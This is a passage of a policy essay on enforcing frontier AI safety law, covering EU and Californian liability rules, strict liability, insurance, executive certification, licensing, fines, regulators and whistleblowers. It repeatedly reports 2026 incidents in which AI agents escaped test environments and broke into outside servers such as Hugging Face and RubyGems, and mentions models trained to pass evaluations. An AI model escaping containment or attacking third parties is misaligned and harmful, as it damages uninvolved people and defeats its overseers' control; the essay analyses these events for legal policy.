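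People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. A patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the older rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany does. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

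### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal made by the European Commission in 2022, would have filled some of the gaps. It covered claims under national laws on fault. Businesses can bring such claims, and in some countries they can recover purely financial losses.

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure before a lawsuit began, so that a victim could find out whether she had a case worth bringing. Courts could have ordered disclosure only about AI systems that the AI Act calls "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

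Courts would also have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did. A victim who proved that a developer had carelessly failed to contain an agent wouldn't have had to explain how this led the agent to attack her. The proposal gives the example of a system that does damage outside its permitted area of operation after someone breached a duty to keep it within that area. The Hugging Face attack fits this example fairly well. For systems that aren't high-risk, though, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. Failing to file a document would not have triggered the presumption, so breaches of most duties like SB 53's would have been little use to a victim.

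The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and published the formal withdrawal that October (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)). The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the law "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that it would have led to fragmented rules across the EU (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). The proposal did leave each country's definition of fault unchanged, but withdrawing it leaves those definitions just as fragmented and gives victims less help with evidence. The announcement came soon after the US vice-president,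 JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), this may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal was already in trouble.

The break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply is incomplete, because a fine under the AI Act does not compensate the company whose servers an agent has broken into.

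### Strict liability

American courts already impose strict liability for a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, argues that they should treat frontier AI the same way. Under negligence law, a developer that follows standard practice will probably pay nothing when a criminal gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, so it would have a reason to work through the Hand formula itself, using everything it knows about its model. Courts would not have to choose between two experts' estimates of the probability of harm.

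In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld writes that many tort scholars expect it to be infeasible in most cases to prove negligence or defects against AI companies, and that mainstream theory treats this as a justification for strict liability. He considers the theory biased towards strict liability.

Judges probably won't make the change alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply that category to dangerous objects that a manufacturer has sold. A legislature could make the change instead. A Rhode Island bill described by AI Frontiers would make developers pay when a model injures someone other than its user, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. Courts would presume that the model had whatever mental state the claim requires, unless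 the developer rebutted that presumption.

### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell, whose comparison of law with conscience came later, gave the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when on regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors, which point in different directions for catastrophic AI harm:

- Knowledge about the risk. If companies understand a danger better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Developers do know their own models best. But governments may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon, so this factor favours liability only moderately.
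- Ability to pay. Suppose a model helps to cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and courts value each death at $10 million. The damage is $10 trillion. A developer worth $1.4 trillion could pay at most 14 percent of it. A safeguard that removes a 0.1 percent chance of this disaster is worth $10 billion to the public but only $1.4 billion to the developer. This factor strongly favours regulation.
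- The chance of escaping suit. If investigators could trace only half of such disasters to the model responsible, the safeguard would be worth just $0.7 billion to the developer. People whose bank passwords a criminal stole with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. A pandemic would attract far more investigation, but the courts might not be working normally afterwards.
- Administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money mostly when somebody gets hurt, whereas regulators need paying every year. That usually favours liability, but it matters little here because so few companies train frontier models.

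Shavell concluded that society should regulate activities directly in important ways if they involve significant hazards to health or the environment. Catastrophic AI risk seems to be such a hazard. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. For AI, liability could cover deleted files and emptied bank accounts, while regulation could focus on disasters too large for any company to pay for.

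### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will do some of the regulator's work by charging careless developers more, as supporters of liability often hope. Their reason is that insurers tried this with computer security and mostly failed.

Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed technical details, then set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes kept details of the failed safeguards out of the record in case a claimant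 obtained them.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, because there is less agreement on which safeguards work and one widely used model could injure thousands of customers at once. They prefer laws like SB 53 that make companies report risks and incidents.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, a standard precaution. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature and still never developed a way to verify customers' security. Frontier AI will change greatly in far less time.

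This is a strong argument against expecting insurers to act as regulators, but a weaker one against liability itself. A developer that can't buy insurance bears the risk with its own money, and the largest developers have a lot to lose.

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company, so he proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. If a model does modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would also pay for the larger risk.

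This works better when near misses are common. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion per incident, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A thousand near misses for every catastrophe would make the developer pay the full cost. With only ten, it would pay $100 billion, or 1 percent. The court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, so experts would again argue over the probability that strict liability was supposed to keep out of the case. Weil concedes that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

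### Making executives answer personally

Liability falls on the company, and anyone inside it can say that safety was someone else's job. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress addressed the same excuse in financial reporting through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A public company's chief executive and finance chief must each certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty.

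A chief executive's signature on a financial report shows who was responsible and makes it awkward for her to say that she never asked about its contents, but it doesn't prove that she knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

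The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further and removes knowledge as an element of the offense. *United States v. Park* (1975) arose after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to a national supermarket chain. The company's president, John Park, said he had delegated the cleaning to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

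An AI law could require a named senior officer to certify, before each hacking test, that someone had checked the test environment's internet connections. If an agent then escaped through an open connection, the state would know whom to question. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, the state wouldn't have to prove that the officer had read an alert. Giving the title to a junior employee wouldn't protect the company's leaders, because the *Park* rule depends on real authority. Fines and bans from senior posts would be reasonable penalties, but prison without proof of fault would not.

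### Safety cases and licences

A licensing law would forbid a developer to release a model, or even to train it, until a regulator agreed. Enforcement would be easy, because the regulator would only have to show that the company had no licence. The question of danger would be argued when the developer applied for the licence, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe enough.

British regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety framework, by contrast, needn't show that the result will be safe. An AI developer's safety case might start from the claim that releasing a model won't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the safeguards block dangerous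 requests and that staff would quickly notice if the safeguards stopped working. Each claim needs evidence, perhaps the results of an outside red team and a timed emergency drill. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument, for example by pointing out that the red team had only a week. If the challenge succeeds, the developer must fix the problem or go without a licence.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and said that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator would need staff who could find such errors, but applicants would have strong reasons to prefer a regulator without them.

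Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to licensing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but his outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

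The strength of a power to block training depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government must show that a training run is too risky, it has to win an argument about probability before the model exists. If the developer must instead show that the run is safe enough, the government can block it for lack of evidence. The waiting period is simpler to enforce because an official can count the days, though someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger".

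### Two kinds of mistake

Moving the burden of proof stops more dangerous models but delays more harmless ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, five of which are unsafe.

If 5 of 100 models are unsafe, a state that must prove danger might stop two of them (40 percent) and wrongly delay about one safe model (1 percent). If developers must prove safety instead, the state might stop four or five unsafe models (90 percent) and wrongly delay about 28 safe ones (30 percent). Nobody has measured the real percentages.

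Changing the rule therefore delays about eleven more safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops (27.5 ÷ 2.5). If each delay costs the public $500 million, the change is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than $5.5 billion of harm on average. That is a low threshold for a model that might help start a pandemic. But if only one model in a thousand is unsafe, the ratio rises to about 580, and the average harm must exceed $290 billion.

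A legislature could do better by moving the burden of proof only for models that show a dangerous capability in tests. Suppose 20 of the 100 models show one, including four of the five unsafe models, and the percentages stay the same.

| Who has the burden of proof | Unsafe models stopped, out of 5 | Safe models delayed, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| The state, for every model | 2 | About 1 |
| The developer, for every model | 4 or 5 | About 28 |
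| The developer, but only for models with a dangerous capability | 4 | 5 or 6 |

The last option keeps most of the protection with about a fifth of the delay. It relies on tests that models can't easily fool and on someone other than the developer running them.

### Objections to making developers prove safety

Delaying a model's approval does harm that is easy to overlook because the victims don't know who they are. If a model that could have helped to find a new antibiotic arrives a year late, some patients will die without anyone blaming the regulator. But people will blame it if it approves a model that causes a disaster, so officials will tend to refuse approval or ask for more tests. A deadline for decisions would help, but if a model counts as approved once the deadline passes, an overworked agency will approve models that it hasn't examined.

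Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. A good safety case needs expensive specialists, and most of them work for the leading developers. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). That suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer proposes the rules, but a capability threshold would remove much of the problem. A start-up with a weaker model wouldn't need a licence, while a start-up whose model could do as much damage as Anthropic's should have to meet the same test.

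A harder objection is that developers can't yet prove their models safe. No current test can rule out rare failures or a hidden objective, so a law that demanded such proof would in effect be a ban. Weil points out that the best available precautions may not be good enough, in which case the responsible choice may be to wait. A legislature that agrees should pass an explicit temporary ban, so that voters can see what it has decided.

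In general, the law should require developers to prove things they can prove now. A developer can show that its test machines have no route to the internet, or that its staff can shut down every copy of an agent within ten minutes. These facts don't make a model safe, but a company that can't establish them shouldn't be running the test.

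## Penalties, staff and access to information

A developer may ignore even a clear duty on which it bears the burden of proof if nobody is likely to check and the fine is small. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker built a formal theory on Bentham's condition that, to deter a breach, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must exceed the gain. Becker added that governments have to hire investigators to catch more offenders, but raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government that wants more deterrence should usually start with the fine.

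California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which can't deter a developer that saves $20 million by skipping tests. New York's maximum is little better. Governor Hochul's office announced it in December 2025 as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's cap on fines, the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is a stronger threat. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million. A fine that large deters a $20 million gain once the chance of a penalty passes about 2.2 percent (20 ÷ 900). The Commission might well impose much less for a first offence, and if the fine were a tenth as large, the chance would have to pass about 22 percent. A start-up with no revenue faces at most €15 million, so the EU, like California, has trouble deterring small companies that have a lot to gain.

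Very high fines have drawbacks too. Judges may refuse to uphold a $900 million fine for filing a form late, and a company that faces ruin for reporting an incident late may hide the incident instead.

### Counting violations

SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation. Suppose a developer's framework promised 25 tests and the developer skipped them all. If each skipped test is a separate violation, the maximum fine is $25 million, and an 80 percent chance of paying it would roughly cancel the $20 million gain. If the whole episode counts as one failure to follow the framework, the maximum is still $1 million.

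Long-running breaches raise the same question. Another California AI law, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, sets a penalty of $5,000 but treats each day as a separate violation. A year-long breach would cost $1.825 million, more than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. SB 53 has no such clause, and a defendant would cite the omission as evidence that legislators didn't want daily counting. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Under that bill, a 100-day breach could cost $25 million.

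SB 53 also gives judges little guidance on setting a penalty below the cap, since it mentions only the "severity" of the violation. California's antitrust law has the same $1 million cap, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* lists factors for the court to consider, including the misconduct's length and persistence. The legislature could easily copy that list into SB 53 and add a daily count of violations.

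### Lost profits, court orders and bad publicity

Disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of a breach, deters poorly on its own. A company that gives back $20 million is only back where it started, and it keeps the money if it isn't caught. Even if a court added SB 53's $1 million fine, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 95 percent (20 ÷ 21) for the breach to lose money on average.

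An order to stop selling a product can cost a company far more. If a month's delay to a release would cost a developer $400 million, a 5 percent chance of such an order is enough to offset the $20 million gain. The EU has this power. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens a case, if the risk is urgent and serious and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

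Officials will hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work, and companies know this. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also points out that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes his suggestion that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company fixes the problem. This restriction would suit the break-ins of 2026 better than a recall, because some of them involved models that weren't on sale.

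Bad publicity can cost more than a fine. If OpenAI's valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion fell by 0.1 percent, its owners would lose $1.4 billion. But investors and customers can react only to breaches they hear about, and SB 53 keeps companies' incident reports confidential.

### The regulators compared

| Body | Relevant skills | How it gets information | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A technical safety unit | Demands for documents; access to models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; limits on sale; recalls |
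| California Attorney General | Litigation | Subpoenas and lawsuits | $1 million per violation of SB 53; court orders under older laws |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Disaster response | Reports from developers and the public | Nothing itself |
| New York's new office | Supervision of banks and insurers, elsewhere in its department | Disclosure statements and incident reports | $1,000 a day for a missing statement; the Attorney General sues over other breaches |
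| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing of models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Nothing |

The AI Office has the strongest powers on this list. Besides source code, it can demand a model's weights and the same access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so the developer can't study the tests and train the next model to pass them.

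The EU AI Office has a small staff for its job. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described vacancies in senior posts, including lead scientific adviser, though the office has since filled the adviser post. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's current staff.

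California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but it mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes and has to leave lawsuits to the Attorney General. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. SB 53 itself provides no money for either office to hire specialists.

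### The AI Office's first four months

Between August, when its enforcement powers began, and early December, the AI Office asked companies many questions but announced no formal proceeding or fine.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

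The office then turned to the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

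The record is thin, but four months is a short time, and the Commission may investigate before it opens a proceeding. It must also send a company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, so any fine is probably months away. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models in testing adds to the delay. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, answers that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market.

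An incident that OpenAI didn't report is a more worrying sign. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file the report the AI Act required. A missing report is about the easiest breach to prove. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May, and the Commission could answer that the failure continued after 2 August. The office should bring that case even if it might lose, because companies will take the reporting duty less seriously if they can ignore it without penalty.

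### Trade secrets and free speech

Outsiders can't always tell which companies a law covers. In January 2026, the only large frontier developer LawAI could identify from public information was OpenAI, whereas Brookings estimates that there are five to eight.

Under SB 53, the developer decides which trade secrets and security details to redact from its published documents. It must describe and justify the redactions, but the statute has no procedure for an official to check them against the original, so the Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to do so. In the text published by AGORA, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's yearly report on incidents will leave out company names. With so few developers, any useful detail might reveal which company was involved, so the report may contain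 very little.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since an exact account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat it. That justifies withholding the account from the public, but not from investigators. The EU handles this distinction better. The Commission collects the full documents and restricts who else can read them. If it uses one firm's secrets as evidence against another company, the accused company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the documents under a duty of confidentiality.

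In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what a government can make companies publish. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts are lenient if a law requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services, but they are much stricter if it requires an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a California law probably compelled large social media companies to take positions on contested political questions by making them report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

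Courts may also block requirements to report confidentially. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments went only to the state. The judges objected that the requirement made companies give opinions about what might harm children.

A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. California could reply that the law lets each company set its own thresholds and requires it to disclose how it manages its own models, rather than its opinion of other people's speech. California's argument seems stronger, especially for plain facts such as which tests the developer ran and the results. A duty to publish an opinion on how dangerous a model is would be easier to challenge.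 Legislators therefore have a constitutional reason, as well as a practical one, to require test results rather than opinions.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials things that no published report contains. Suppose 50 people at a developer know about a breach and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If only five people know, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

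California protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53, even if she turns out to be wrong. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when they come from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

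LawAI worries that this will discourage people, because an engineer would have to judge whether more than fifty people could die or be seriously injured in a single incident. It is also unclear whether the term covers everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

An earlier version of the bill extended this protection to contractors as well as employees, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous abilities. It doesn't protect outside evaluation firms either. Reporting a hazard is therefore riskiest for some of the people most likely to find one.

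SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports with directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she believes her concern in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for it. If her concern is honest but poorly supported and her manager works out who she is, she could be fired and have no claim under SB 53. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so an employee's suit for damages is the more serious threat to the company.

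There are no official figures yet on how often people have used these protections. The Attorney General's first yearly summary of employee reports is due on 1 January 2027.

Rewards might bring more people forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A single violation of SB 53 wouldn't meet that threshold, because the fine can't exceed $1 million.

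### Simple duties or more staff first

Some people conclude from the regulators' weakness that legislatures should impose only simple duties, such as filing a document or meeting a deadline. A team of 40 can't examine every new model in depth, but it can notice a missing report and prove the breach from its own files. The RubyGems incident is a reason not to rely too much on such duties, since an office can know about a simple breach and still do nothing.

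Others want to build up the regulators first. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing. Uuk describes an open letter calling for staff who can verify providers' claims about compute and test results, because the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Outside auditors could do some of this checking, but officials would still have to judge the audits.

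The complaint is fair, but postponing enforcement until the staff arrive would be a mistake. Pour Demain's target date for staffing is 2030, and officials learn to investigate partly through practice. The AI Office, for example, found out that voluntary documents weren't enough only by reading them.

Which reform should come first depends on whether the fine or the chance of a penalty is too low. Suppose new investigators raise that chance from 2 to 4 percent. For the developer with a $30 billion turnover, the expected EU fine rises from $18 million to $36 million, enough to deter the $20 million breach. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation rises from $20,000 to $40,000, still too little to deter a large developer. So the EU should hire more investigators now, while California should raise its cap on fines before spending much on investigators.

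Staff would be easy to fund. A levy of 0.01 percent of revenue on six developers that each take in $30 billion a year would raise $18 million a year, enough for about 70 specialists at $250,000 each. A regulator funded by the industry might become too friendly with it, but the risk is smaller than with an auditor, because a developer can't switch to a more lenient regulator as it can with auditors.
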